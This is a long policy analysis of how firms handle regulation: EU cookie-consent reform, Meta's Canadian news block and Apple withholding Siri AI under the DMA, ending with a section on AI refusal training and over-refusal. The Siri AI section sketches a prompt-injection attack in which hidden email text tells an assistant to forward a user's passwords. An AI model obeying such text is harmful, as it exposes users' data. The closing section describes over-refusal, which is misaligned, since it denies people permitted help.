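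"Cookie fatigue" became an argument for quite different reforms. Euroconsumers (2025), a consumer organisation, proposed replacing the "strict consent-only approach" to personalisation with reliance on legitimate interest, a ground in the GDPR that lets a company use data without asking if its reasons outweigh the person's rights. In a joint statement published by the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2026), business chambers also supported tackling cookie fatigue and asked for the same ground, but they opposed letting people refuse consent once in their browser. Companies that profit from tracking could cite the annoyance as a reason to ask for consent less often, regardless of who had caused it.

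On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend several digital laws. It included five main changes for cookies:

- Sites would no longer need consent for a list of low-risk purposes.
- Visitors could refuse with a single click.
- After a refusal, a site could not ask again for six months.
- People could set their preferences once, in the browser, and sites would have to respect them.
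- Media companies would not have to respect the browser signal.

The Commission claimed that half of private websites and 80 per cent of public ones would no longer need a banner. Bruegel points out that these figures include sites that already don't need one. The browser signal would have done more for people who visit many commercial sites, but the Commission planned for it to apply within 24 months of the law's entry into force, compared with six months for the other cookie rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

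### Where the proposal stands

The browser signal lost support among the member states during 2026. Kollnig writes that Google warned governments that advertising revenue would collapse, and that the governments feared for news publishers already short of money. The media exemption should have eased some of that fear. By June, the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, had a draft without the signal. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, told Netzpolitik that after decades of complaints about EU bureaucracy, the Commission wanted to abolish cookie banners while Google and some governments insisted on keeping them.

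The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the position would leave the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive and drop the browser signal. Sites would still get new exemptions from consent, for instance to measure their audience or keep a device secure. They would have to let users refuse in one click or an equally simple way, and could not ask again for four months. Germany thought three months was enough. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to a later Netzpolitik article, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

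None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have proposed 1,840 amendments to the bill, and Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*, a Croatian business report, says that the lead negotiators want a committee vote before February 2027. Parliament must agree its position before talks with the Council can start. On 29 June 2026, the EU adopted a separate bill from the same package, but it amends the AI Act and does not change the cookie rules.

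### Was the law badly designed?

Some critics argue that even honest websites could not have made this law work well. The law firm Freshfields objects that the ePrivacy Directive covers far more than cookies, including smart devices that did not exist when the EU wrote it. A company may need consent to read information from a device and then a separate legal ground under the GDPR to use that information. Critics also doubt that people can make so many decisions. In the American experiment, only 17 of 1,280 answers selected particular purposes or companies, although the GDPR requires consent to be specific. Nouwens and colleagues concluded that the frequency of the requests was a problem whatever their design. Bruegel agrees that even a fully compliant system would tire people out.

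Defenders of the law reply that websites chose to track their visitors and made refusal difficult, while regulators were slow to stop them. The French figures support them, since many sites added a refusal button after CNIL fined Google. Kollnig adds that a better way of asking already exists in the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells sites not to sell or share a user's data. People in California have been able to use it since 2020. Twelve American states now require sites to honour it, and online advertising has not collapsed. This is weaker evidence for Europe than it sounds, because the American signal covers only the sale and sharing of data, and companies may carry on until someone objects, whereas European law requires them to get consent first.

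Both sides have a point, but about different problems. Enforcement can remove the ticked boxes and hidden buttons, and has partly done so. It can do little about the number of requests, because the law has each site ask separately. The law also left the wording and layout of the requests to the sites, which profit when users consent. A browser setting would reduce the number of requests, but Bruegel warns that many browser makers also earn money from personal data and could make their own settings just as confusing.

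## Meta's removal of news in Canada

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required large platforms to bargain with publishers over payment for news, but only if they carried news. That made the law easier to avoid than Europe's consent rules, which require a website that tracks its visitors to ask for their consent, even if it asks badly. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed news from both in Canada in August 2023, and the block was still in place in early December 2026.

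### Who had to bargain

The Government of Canada's *Online News Act* (2023) applies to a search engine, social network or similar platform if two things are true:

- The platform makes news from news outlets available to people in Canada. It does this if it reproduces any portion of the news or helps people reach it, for example through an index or a ranking.
- Its operator has much more bargaining power than news businesses, judging by its size, its strategic advantage over them and its position in the market.

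In practice, the Online News Act covered only Google and Meta. It exempts private messaging services. The government argued, in a release carried by Newswire.ca, that platforms profit from news through the advertisements beside it and through what they learn about readers. The Act therefore required platforms to negotiate with publishers, who could bargain as a group. If negotiation and mediation failed, an arbitration panel could decide the terms. If a platform made its own agreements with a broad range of publishers, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), which enforces the Act, could exempt it from this process for up to five years.

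The Act does not require platforms to carry news, and a platform that carries none has nothing to bargain over. One clause says the Act should be interpreted with the aim of ensuring that news is available "without undue manipulation or interference". But that clause concerns platforms the Act already covers, so it is a weak basis for forcing Meta to show news.

### Meta left and Google paid

Meta announced the block on 22 June 2023, the day the Act became law, according to Mondaq. *When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024) quotes Meta as having said in May that the law rested on a "fundamentally flawed premise". Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, later argued before a parliamentary committee that publishers gained from the readers Facebook sent them, and that the law misrepresented who was benefiting whom, according to the Western Standard's *Federal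 government in discussions with Meta over return of news content*. Meta would also have had trouble predicting its bill, since an arbitration panel could have set it.

Google faced the same law and had also threatened to remove news, but it agreed to pay C$100 million a year instead. The CRTC granted it an exemption in October 2024. Nearly two thirds of the money goes to print media. The public broadcaster, CBC, can receive at most C$7 million, and other broadcasters at most C$30 million.

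Google's agreement shows that Meta had another lawful option, but that option may have been less attractive to Meta than to Google. People may switch to another search engine if Google can't find the news, whereas Facebook users also come for their friends and groups. To use invented figures, if news earns Meta C$20 million a year in Canada and a settlement would cost C$60 million a year, removing news leaves Meta C$40 million a year better off than settling, even if Canada never changes the law. If Google would lose C$300 million a year from people searching elsewhere, it is better off paying C$100 million a year to keep news.

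The block's timing is harder to explain by cost. The duty to pay took effect on 19 December 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Act respecting online communications platforms*, but Meta had finished removing news by 9 August. It could have carried news for four more months without paying anyone under the Act. Perhaps its engineers needed time to test the block, or its lawyers wanted a margin before the deadline. Blocking early also put pressure on the government while it was still settling the details of the scheme.

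Meta had seen such pressure work in Australia, whose bargaining code News Media Canada, the publishers' association, describes as the model for the Canadian Act. In February 2021, while the Australian parliament was still debating the code, Facebook blocked news there for about a week. The government agreed to amendments that required the treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers, and to give the platform a month's notice, before applying the code to it. The amendments also required mediation before arbitration. Facebook then restored news and signed deals with several publishers. Canada's parliament had already passed its law when Meta acted, so a similar concession would have been harder to grant.

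### What publishers lost

Parker and colleagues belong to the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto. They collected every post from 987 Canadian news pages on Facebook between June and December 2023 and compared the averages before and after the block. "Engagement" in the table means reactions, comments and shares.

| After the block, as a share of the level before | National outlets | Local outlets |
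|---|---|---|
| Posts | 63% | 47% |
| Engagement | 36% | 15% |

Almost half of the local outlets had stopped posting on Facebook by the end of September. The study has no control group outside Canada, so it can't rule out other causes, but few would produce such a large, sudden fall. The remaining activity came partly from readers abroad, who could still see the pages, and from a few outlets that Meta had failed to block.

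A second study, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality*, compared the same few weeks in early summer 2023 and 2024 across five social networks. Of 713 local outlets that had been active, 212 no longer posted on any of the networks. Canadian outlets as a whole had lost 85 per cent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram and 43 per cent across all five networks. Growth on TikTok made up for little of the loss.

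The study also estimates that Canadians saw news 11 million fewer times a day. This figure is rough because it assumes that each lost reaction, comment or share represented 18 lost views on Facebook and 57 on Instagram, ratios taken from American research. A local journalist quoted by Darpan Magazine guessed that a good exclusive now reached perhaps a fifth of its former audience.

All these figures measure how visible news was on social media. Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* criticizes the second study for lacking data on visits to the outlets' own websites and apps, which matter more to their income. An outlet that stopped posting had not necessarily closed. The Observatory receives some of its funding from Canadian Heritage, the department responsible for the Act.

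### What users lost

Parker and colleagues examined 1.5 million posts in 589 political and community Facebook groups that had often shared news, and found no change in the number of posts or the average number of reactions after Meta removed news. In a sample of 60 groups, the number of people posting also held steady. They concluded that Meta had removed news "without suffering any loss in engagement of their user base". They did not have data on Meta's advertising revenue, but the profit Meta lost by making its product worse (L in the payoff condition set out earlier) was probably small.

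Some users got around the block by posting screenshots of Canadian news. In the sampled groups, these posts rose from about 19 a week to 68. Political groups had about 192 fewer posts a week with links to Canadian news, but the screenshots drew about as many total reactions as the links had. Publishers got no traffic from the screenshots because readers couldn't click through to their sites.

The same study tested whether unreliable sites had replaced news. In political groups, links to known misinformation sites fell from 2.8 to 1.4 per cent of all links, though this measure misses false claims in text, images and videos. The Observatory later stated that Canadians now follow politics on Meta's platforms through a "less factual lens", but the later study did not test this claim, and the link figures do not support it.

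The most serious charge against Meta concerned the wildfires that spread through northern Canada soon after the block began. In earlier years, local outlets had used Facebook to tell people where fires were spreading and what safety orders were in force. Government accounts remained visible, but Parker and colleagues write that these could not deal with the confusion and misinformation in small rural communities. They base this on a report in Wired, not their own data, and nobody has measured how many people missed a warning. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau called on Meta to let news back in, but it kept the block in place, even though the duty to pay was still months away.

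Broadcasters and publishers had meanwhile filed an antitrust complaint that accused Meta of abusing its dominant position.

### Do screenshots count as news?

The screenshots also raised doubts about whether Meta had complied. The Act covers news in any format and any portion of a news item, so hosting a screenshot of half an article arguably counts as making news available. In the Observatory's July 2024 survey, 36 per cent of Canadians who used Meta's platforms said they had seen news or news links there in the previous six months.

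The CRTC asked Meta in October 2024 how it was complying. Meta answered in confidence and refused to publish its letter. According to Castanet's *Meta fights CRTC, refuses to publicly release info on news blocking measures*, Meta said users could exploit the details to get news past the block. The heritage minister's office replied that Meta considered itself "above oversight in the public interest". The letter, released on the CRTC's order, showed that Meta blocked web addresses, pages and accounts that it had identified as news outlets. Meta did not discuss screenshots in the letter.

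In December 2025 the CRTC told Meta that its staff had noted these steps and would keep monitoring. In *CRTC Says No Regulatory Action Planned Against Meta For Blocking News Links*, Geist (2025), a law professor and critic of the Act, considers this the right decision. He argues that the Act always gave platforms three ways to comply: stop linking to news, negotiate a payment, or accept arbitration.

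Fifteen local television stations asked the CRTC to make Meta bargain, according to CityNews' *Local TV stations ask regulator to force Meta to pay* (2026). They submitted examples of copied text, screenshots and video clips, and argued that the Act sets no minimum amount of news. They also said that Meta had banned some of their pages but not their competitors' pages. Meta's lawyer replied that the company was not an operator under the Act and would take no further steps. The CRTC had not ruled by 21 November 2026, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026), a blog post hostile to Meta.

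The stations have a reasonable argument from the text, but winning might not bring them any money, because Meta could respond by removing screenshots as well.

### Whom Canadians blamed

According to the Observatory, the public outcry in 2023 was directed partly at Meta and partly at the Liberal government. Poll results were also mixed. Before the block, 61 per cent of Canadians told the Angus Reid Institute that technology companies should compensate news organisations, CTV News reported. Yet 48 per cent wanted the Act rescinded, according to Freezenet's *Messaging Fail*. The Angus Reid Institute's *While Canadians say ‘Big Tech’ should pay to share Canadian news* (2023) attributes the opposition to worry about losing access to news, so Meta and Google's threats may have been working.

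Six weeks into the block, Leger's *Canadians’ Perspectives on Bill C-18* found that 43 per cent supported the Act, 31 per cent opposed it, and 59 per cent thought Meta should lift the block. The two polling firms asked different questions, so these results don't prove that opinion had moved towards the Act. None of these questions directly measured whom people blamed, and someone could want Meta to restore news while still thinking that the government provoked the dispute.

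Most Canadians did not know about the block, so it was unlikely to cause much backlash against either the law or Meta. In the July 2024 survey, only 22 per cent of Canadians knew that Facebook and Instagram blocked news, and 70 per cent of Facebook's users said they still used it for news. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Canada's online information ecosystem has fundamentally changed* (2026) reports that awareness was still only 41 per cent among Facebook users and 26 per cent among Instagram users.

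### The talks over an exemption

Meta has had more useful support from the United States government. In December 2025 the United States Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, raised concerns about the Act before a review of the North American trade agreement. The following month, Global News' *Ottawa, Meta remain in talks to restore news after ban* reported that the Canadian government was discussing the return of news with Meta. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said he stood by the law but would be "flexible" in the trade negotiations. Canada had already withdrawn a digital services tax in 2025 under American pressure.

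On 17 November 2026 Politico, citing an unnamed official, reported that Meta and the Canadian government had been close to a deal before the trade talks collapsed in August. According to CityNews' *Minister says discussions with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal* (2026), Meta would be exempt from the Act if it restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and funded two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money. Miller would not discuss the talks, but Juno News' *Liberals in confidential talks with Meta to reverse Facebook news ban* quotes him as saying that Meta "could always put news back online".

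Earlier that month, Curran had said that trade talks would "very likely" settle the matter and that she hoped news would return by the end of the year. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, reads her remark as a pressure tactic. Whatever its purpose, Meta has openly tied the return of news to relief from the law. The block is therefore strategic degradation as well as withholding, even if Meta would have blocked news for the savings alone.

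The reported commercial deals would apparently cover the use of news in Meta's AI products. Meta already has such deals with Reuters, News Corp and others, but not with any Canadian publisher. Canada's broadcasters think such deals contradict Meta's claim that news is worth little. *Canadian news publishers worried about Meta's new terms of service* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes the president of their association, who suspected that new terms would let Meta collect material from publishers' websites. Meta denied that the terms were about news sites. Meta's position could also be consistent, since an article may add little to a Facebook feed but still help a chatbot answer questions about current events.

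The Act was still in force in early December 2026. The Commons heritage committee had recommended upholding it in trade negotiations, and the union Unifor urged Miller in *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026) to reject any deal worth less than Google's C$100 million a year. Geist (2026) argues in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* that the government has largely given up on making platforms pay and is using taxpayers' money instead. The 2026 budget included about C$1.5 billion for culture and news, though Google also continues to pay.

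The CRTC can grant an exemption under the Act only if the platform's agreements give publishers fair compensation for the news it makes available, and if many independent local outlets benefit. The reported terms, deals with a few chosen publishers for training or running AI products, would probably not meet those conditions, so the government might have to amend the law to give Meta what it wants.

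## Apple and the European Union's Digital Markets Act

Meta avoided Canada's law by dropping news. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids circumvention, yet Apple has withheld several iPhone features from its European customers, most recently a new version of its voice assistant, Siri. Before that, Apple gave competitors access to the iPhone on terms that discouraged them from using that access. The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, fined Apple €500 million over one set of those terms.

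### What Apple has to allow

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) applies to "gatekeepers", very large firms whose platforms other businesses need in order to reach customers. A platform normally has to have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The Commission designated Apple a gatekeeper for its App Store in September 2023, and Apple then had six months to comply. Its designation now also covers the iPhone and iPad operating systems and the Safari browser. Four duties matter most here:

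- *Steering* (Article 5(4)): Apple must let app developers tell customers about offers elsewhere and sell to them there, free of charge.
- *Payment* (Article 5(7)): it may not make developers use its own payment system.
- *App stores* (Article 6(4)): it must let people install rival app stores, and apps from outside its own store.
- *Interoperability* (Article 6(7)): it must give rival products free and effective access to the same device functions that its own products use.

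The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* uses smartwatches as an example of interoperability. Owners of another company's watch should be able to see pictures in their iPhone notifications and reply from the watch, as Apple Watch owners can. In March 2025, the Commission adopted two decisions specifying what Apple had to do, according to SCL's *European Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025). One covered nine connectivity features for watches, headphones and similar devices, and the other covered how Apple handles developers' requests for access.

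Under the interoperability duty, each time Apple gives one of its own services new control over the iPhone, rivals can claim the same control. They gain no such claim if Apple doesn't launch the service.

### The ban on circumvention

Article 13 of the DMA forbids gatekeepers from undermining their duties by any means, including contracts, commercial terms, technical measures and interface design. A gatekeeper also may not degrade the quality of its platform for people who exercise their rights under the DMA, or make those rights "unduly difficult" to exercise, for instance by presenting a choice in a way that isn't neutral. Apple would plainly break this rule if it slowed down an iPhone because the owner had installed a rival app store.

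Article 13 is much easier to apply than the narrow versions of abuse of right because the Commission does not have to prove why a firm acted. If the Commission suspects circumvention, it can open proceedings and specify what the firm must do. It can also fine a firm that breaks its duties up to 10 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20 per cent for repeated infringements.

Withholding a feature is harder to treat as a violation of the ban. If Apple withholds a feature from the whole EU, it treats people who use a rival app store no worse than people who don't. It also doesn't deny rivals a function that its own products have on European iPhones, because its own products don't have it there either. The Commission accepts that the gatekeeper alone decides whether to launch a product in the EU.

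### Fees and warning screens

In January 2024 Apple announced how it would comply with the Act. Large developers had been paying it 30 per cent of their digital sales. A developer that wanted to distribute an app outside the App Store had to accept new terms, under which it paid no commission on those sales but owed a Core Technology Fee. The fee was €0.50 for each customer who installed the app, counted once a year, after the first million. Rival app stores owed the fee from their first customer.

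The table compares what two hypothetical apps would owe Apple. Each has €10 million of digital sales a year in the EU, but one has 2 million installs and the other 10 million. The comparison excludes the cost of processing payments and hosting downloads elsewhere.

| Installs a year | App Store, 30% commission | Outside it, 2024 terms | Outside it, 5% commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | €3 million | €0.5 million | €0.5 million |
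| 10 million | €3 million | €4.5 million | €0.5 million |

The fee made leaving attractive for an app with a few high-spending customers, but expensive for a popular app whose customers spent little. A very large app that earned less than about €1.67 per install would have paid more by leaving, since 30 per cent of €1.67 is €0.50. This mattered to rival stores because popular free apps are the most likely to persuade people to install a new store. In May 2024, Apple exempted developers with no revenue from the fee and gave small companies a three-year grace period.

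The Act's wording gave Apple an argument for charging a fee, because the articles on steering and interoperability include the phrase "free of charge" but the one on app stores does not. Apple also maintained that it deserved payment for the tools and technology it supplies to developers, whichever store sells the app.

When customers tapped a link to buy something on a developer's website, the iPhone displayed a full-screen warning that they were leaving the app and that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of the purchase. Installing a rival app store took several steps, with more warnings along the way. The DMA lets Apple help users protect themselves against unsafe apps, but only through measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. One accurate warning might pass that test, but a long series that customers don't see when they buy from Apple looks more like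 the cookie banners that hid the refusal button on a second page.

The Commission told Apple in June 2024 that its steering rules appeared to break the DMA. Developers could not state prices inside their apps, and Apple charged them for purchases customers made within seven days of following a link. The Commission accepted that Apple could charge for bringing a developer a new customer, but thought these fees went further than necessary. It confirmed the breach on 23 April 2025 and imposed the €500 million fine. That was less than 0.2 per cent of Apple's worldwide sales of about $391 billion in its 2024 financial year. Apple appealed.

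The fine concerned only steering. On the same day, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that the Core Technology Fee, the eligibility rules and the confusing installation process discouraged the use of other app stores. Apple has since changed its terms more than once. Pplware's *Não está fácil! Apple e UE já se reuniram 250 vezes* reports that on 1 October 2026 a 5 per cent commission on digital sales replaced the fee for apps distributed outside the App Store. The popular app now has a strong reason to leave the App Store, as the last column of the table shows.

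Apple's steering rules turned out to be illegal, so they, like Southern Pacific's merger of two trains in 1964, are not an example of complying with the letter of the law. The Core Technology Fee is a better example, because it let Apple offer the choice the DMA required while ensuring that many developers would lose money by taking it. Apple could have charged a percentage of sales from the start, as it now does, so the need to recover costs does not explain why it chose a fee that fell hardest on the apps that rival stores most needed.

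### Features held back from 2024

In February 2024, Apple announced that iPhones in the EU would no longer run web apps, which are websites that people save to the home screen and open like ordinary apps. The DMA required Apple to allow browsers built on other companies' engines. Apple argued that letting those engines run web apps raised security and privacy problems that it could solve only by building a new system. It reversed the decision about two weeks later, on 1 March, after talks with the Commission. In the Commission's view, the DMA neither required nor justified the removal. Apple's security concern may have been real, but its reversal showed that removing web apps was not its only option.

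That June, Apple said regulatory uncertainty would keep three new features out of the EU that year. They included Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools, and iPhone Mirroring, which lets people see and control their phone from a Mac. Apple later held back Live Translation, which translates a conversation through its AirPods earphones.

| Feature | Available elsewhere | Available on iPhones in the EU |
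|---|---|---|
| iPhone Mirroring | September 2024 | Still withheld in September 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | End of March 2025 |
| Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Siri AI (trial version) | September 2026 | Still withheld in version 27.2 of the software |

BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, cites Live Translation as a sign that Apple delays and obstructs, because Apple blamed the DMA for the feature's absence and then released it a few months later under the same law. Apple said that complying had taken extra engineering work. The three-month delay is consistent with that explanation, but also with Apple wanting its complaint heard before it complied. The release shows that the DMA did not make the feature impossible.

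In September 2025, Apple called on the EU to repeal the DMA and replace it with a more suitable law. Its statement listed iPhone Mirroring, Live Translation and two map features among the things Europeans were missing. Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage* reports that the Commission has said it will not repeal or change the law in response to Apple's complaints.

### The dispute over Siri AI

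On 8 June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen and carry out tasks across several apps. The same day, Apple said it would not include the assistant in the EU versions of iOS 27 and iPadOS 27, that year's iPhone and iPad software. Apple Watches in the EU would not have it either, because they need an iPhone that does. EU users would still get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Lefebvre (2026) explains in *Siri AI en Europe* that the DMA's gatekeeper rules do not cover those systems.

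In its statement *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, Apple blamed the delay on regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the DMA. Apple said the Commission wanted any virtual assistant to have direct access to private data and control over other apps from the day Siri AI launched. According to Apple, this would let rival assistants read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's supervision.

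Apple said it had offered a safer alternative, the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary on the phone through which rival assistants could use the same functions as Siri AI. Apple would have launched Siri AI in the EU immediately and phased in the intermediary over 18 months. According to the statement, "The European Commission said no", and it had not agreed to any of Apple's other proposals.

The Commission replied the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe*. He said Apple had failed to develop an interoperability solution that met EU privacy and security standards. According to a fuller report in Il Sole 24 Ore, he told reporters that Apple had instead asked for an exemption from its duties for at least 18 months. Another spokesman, Ricardo Cardoso, said nothing in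 the DMA stops Apple from introducing new products, according to InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri AI και τον DMA* (2026).

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Apple's "gradual rollout" and the Commission's "exemption" appear to refer to the same 18 months. During that time Siri AI would have had access to phone functions that rivals were still waiting for, which Article 6(7) does not allow. The DMA also leaves the Commission little room to waive the duty. The Commission can suspend a duty that threatens the economic viability of a gatekeeper's business in the EU because of exceptional circumstances beyond the firm's control, and it can grant exemptions for public health or public security. Apple's plan does not fit easily under either provision.

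Apple and the Commission disagree mainly about the intermediary. Apple says it would have given rivals the same capabilities as Siri AI. The Commission says Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply. Heute's *Apple-KI*, an Austrian news report, reports that Apple's compromise proposals, including an isolating layer between assistants and the phone, did not go far enough for the regulators. Apple's statement does not describe the intermediary in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether a rival assistant would have worked as well through it as Siri AI does without it.

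### What has happened since

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, held a video call on 30 June. The call was reported as "constructive" in Stanciuc's *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (2026), but Siri AI stayed blocked. In September, Apple released iOS 27 with a trial version of Siri AI in other markets and without it in the EU. In October, Infobae's *Apple aplazaría varios meses la llegada de Siri AI* (2026) reported a forecast by Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman that Europeans might wait about five months, as they had for Apple Intelligence. Gurman's best case was a launch around the end of March 2027.

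Apple also began to sound more conciliatory. In June it had accused the regulators of refusing to "engage constructively". At a product launch that autumn, it said it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward, according to mobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*. But Europeans were now missing hardware as well, because Apple did not offer them the HomeView, a new home tablet with a speaker. A later post, mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU*, relays second-hand optimism from an Apple event and suggests that an agreement about rival app stores had eased the talks. Neither Apple nor the Commission has confirmed a date. Fakti.bg's *Apple includes news media in Siri AI responses* reports that Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones, iPads and watches in software version 27.2.

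### How strong is the security argument?

An assistant that can read messages and act on them creates a serious risk. Suppose a user asks it to summarise the day's email, and one message contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the user's passwords to a stranger. An assistant that can't tell the user's instructions from the stranger's may obey. The more apps it controls, the more damage it can do. Apple points out in its statement that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal personal data.

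This danger also applies to Siri AI. To justify treating rivals differently, Apple has to show either that its own assistant resists such attacks better or that Apple can't check whether rival assistants resist them. Either may be true. Apple designs Siri AI together with the phone, and if it had to admit every assistant, some would come from companies that take less care.

The DMA takes some account of this. Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures so that interoperability does not compromise the "integrity" of its operating system, virtual assistant or device features. Apple could argue that this wording is too narrow. The separate rules on messaging services allow measures to protect "integrity, security and privacy", but Article 6(7) does not mention security or privacy. An assistant that leaks someone's photos may leave the operating system intact.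 But Apple must still comply with EU data protection and cybersecurity law, and the Commission says that rivals would get access only with the user's consent. Consent would not stop the attack in the email example, because the user would have agreed to let the assistant read the inbox.

The 18-month head start is the weakest part of Apple's case. If the intermediary makes rivals' access safe, the security argument supports withholding that access until the intermediary is ready, but it does not justify giving Siri AI exclusive access in the meantime. Apple could reply that Europeans would get a useful product sooner and rivals would be no worse off than before. The Commission answers that a head start could entrench Apple in a market that is just forming, which the DMA was meant to prevent.

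As a gatekeeper, Apple could also ask the Commission to assess whether its planned measures would be effective, though the Commission could decline. If the Commission opens proceedings to specify what a gatekeeper must do, it has six months to decide. Neither side's account of the Siri AI talks mentions a request for such an assessment.

### Was it retaliation?

Critics accused Apple of holding Siri AI back to put pressure on the EU. In *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, Nicolas (2026) found the delay less remarkable than the unusually sharp press release announcing it, in which Apple tried to establish early on who was to blame. Neither Nicolas nor the Commission cites an internal document linking the delay to a campaign for repeal, so the accusation has to rest on Apple's conduct.

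Apple may have had a less harmful option. Siri AI includes writing tools, a camera mode and an app for revisiting conversations, and it can act across apps. MobiFlip argues that Apple could have launched it without some extras, as Google does with its Gemini assistant in Europe. This is plausible, but even a writing tool may use phone functions that rivals could then demand to use, so Apple's lawyers could not be sure that a smaller package would avoid the problem.

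Google is the closest comparison, since the same article applies to it. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how rival AI services should get equal access to Android, Google's phone software. In April it proposed measures that would let those services send an email through the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo. Google kept offering Gemini during the proceedings, but Gemini was already on Android phones, and withdrawing a product that people use is harder than not launching a new one. Google has complied unhelpfully in other ways. In 2024 it removed a link to Google Maps from its search results as part of its effort to stop favouring its own services, and the Commission said that it had neither endorsed nor imposed the change. Markeviciute (2026) writes that a growing number of technology companies are delaying or withholding features in the EU. This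 could mean that the law is hard to comply with or that the companies have all learned the same tactic.

Apple also withheld Siri AI in China while it worked through local requirements, which gives some support to its account, since it shows that Apple does hold products back when it has not settled what a regulator will allow. But Apple mentioned China in neutral terms, while it issued a long statement about Europe with a headline that began "Due to DMA". Apple may have judged it safer to criticise Brussels than Beijing, but the contrast still suggests that the European statement had a political purpose as well as an informative one.

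Siri AI was also late everywhere. Lautier recounts in *Fiasco Siri* that Apple promised a smarter Siri in June 2024, advertised it on television and then postponed it in March 2025. Apple denied the accusations in an American lawsuit over the advertisements but agreed to pay $250 million to settle it. MobiFlip suspects that Apple still had not finished the product in 2026 and found it convenient to blame the EU. Apple released it elsewhere that September, so unfinished work cannot fully explain why it left Europe out. But the trial version worked in only a few languages, not including German, so Apple gave up less by leaving Europe out than it would have with a finished product.

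Apple might hold out even if it expected to launch in the end. Suppose, using invented figures, that Siri AI would earn €200 million a year in the EU while Apple had exclusive access, and €80 million a year once rivals had the same access. An 18-month head start would then be worth an extra €180 million. Each year of waiting would cost Apple the €80 million it could have earned by launching and sharing access immediately, so if it were certain to win the head start, it could wait up to two and a quarter years. With only a one in four chance of winning, waiting would be worthwhile for just under seven months. Withholding a product can therefore be a way to bargain over how the Commission applies a law, as well as a protest against the law itself.

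Apple withheld two earlier features, Apple Intelligence and Live Translation, then released both without any change to the DMA, so the law alone cannot explain why they were missing. Engineering and legal caution may account for delays of three to five months. For Siri AI, Apple asked for something it had reason to think the law did not permit, publicly blamed the regulator for refusing it, and had called for the DMA's repeal nine months earlier. Pressure was therefore likely at least part of Apple's purpose, although the company may also sincerely believe that the access is unsafe.

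### Whom users blame

There is little evidence on whom Europeans blame. The ABC News headline *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) sums up what most readers would have learned from the news. The most popular comment on the MacRumors report, with 85 votes, sided with the EU, but most of the other top-rated comments blamed European politicians or the DMA. The top commenter also wrongly claimed that Apple had not done the same in China. These commenters are Apple enthusiasts from around the world, so their views are weak evidence of what the European public thinks.

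Markeviciute thinks the Siri AI delay has turned the DMA from a debate among Brussels specialists into a consumer issue, and asks what measurable benefits the law has brought. The Commission can point to a few, including Mozilla's report that use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after Apple had to show people a choice of browsers. But people who switched browsers may not know that the DMA was the reason, while Apple has told everyone who is missing Siri AI that the DMA is to blame.

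The campaign has not changed the Commission's position so far. The Commission described any change to EU digital law as a "red line" in trade talks with the United States. The DMA requires a review every three years, and the first was due in May 2026. Article 6(7) remains in force, and the talks over Siri AI are about how Apple can comply with it.

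## Refusals, filters and warnings in AI models

Apple kept Siri AI off European iPhones. An AI developer that does release its model can still make it safer or less useful by choosing which requests it answers. A chatbot should refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. Refusing a harmless request that it should answer, such as a chemistry student's homework question, is called over-refusal.

### How developers restrict a model

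Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer trains the model on examples of requests to decline and requests to answer, and rewards the responses the developer wants. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its most capable public model, says the biology examples came partly from real conversations and partly from invented ones based on threat scenarios. A model can generalise badly from such examples and, for example, treat any question containing the word "kill" as dangerous, including a programmer's question about how to kill a process. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk.

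Classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers. OpenAI uses two stages for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation involves one of these subjects. If it does, a slower model assesses what kind of threat the answer might pose and blocks the answer if the risk is high. In higher-risk settings, another classifier monitors activity inside Astra as it writes. If it detects a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether the content is harmful.

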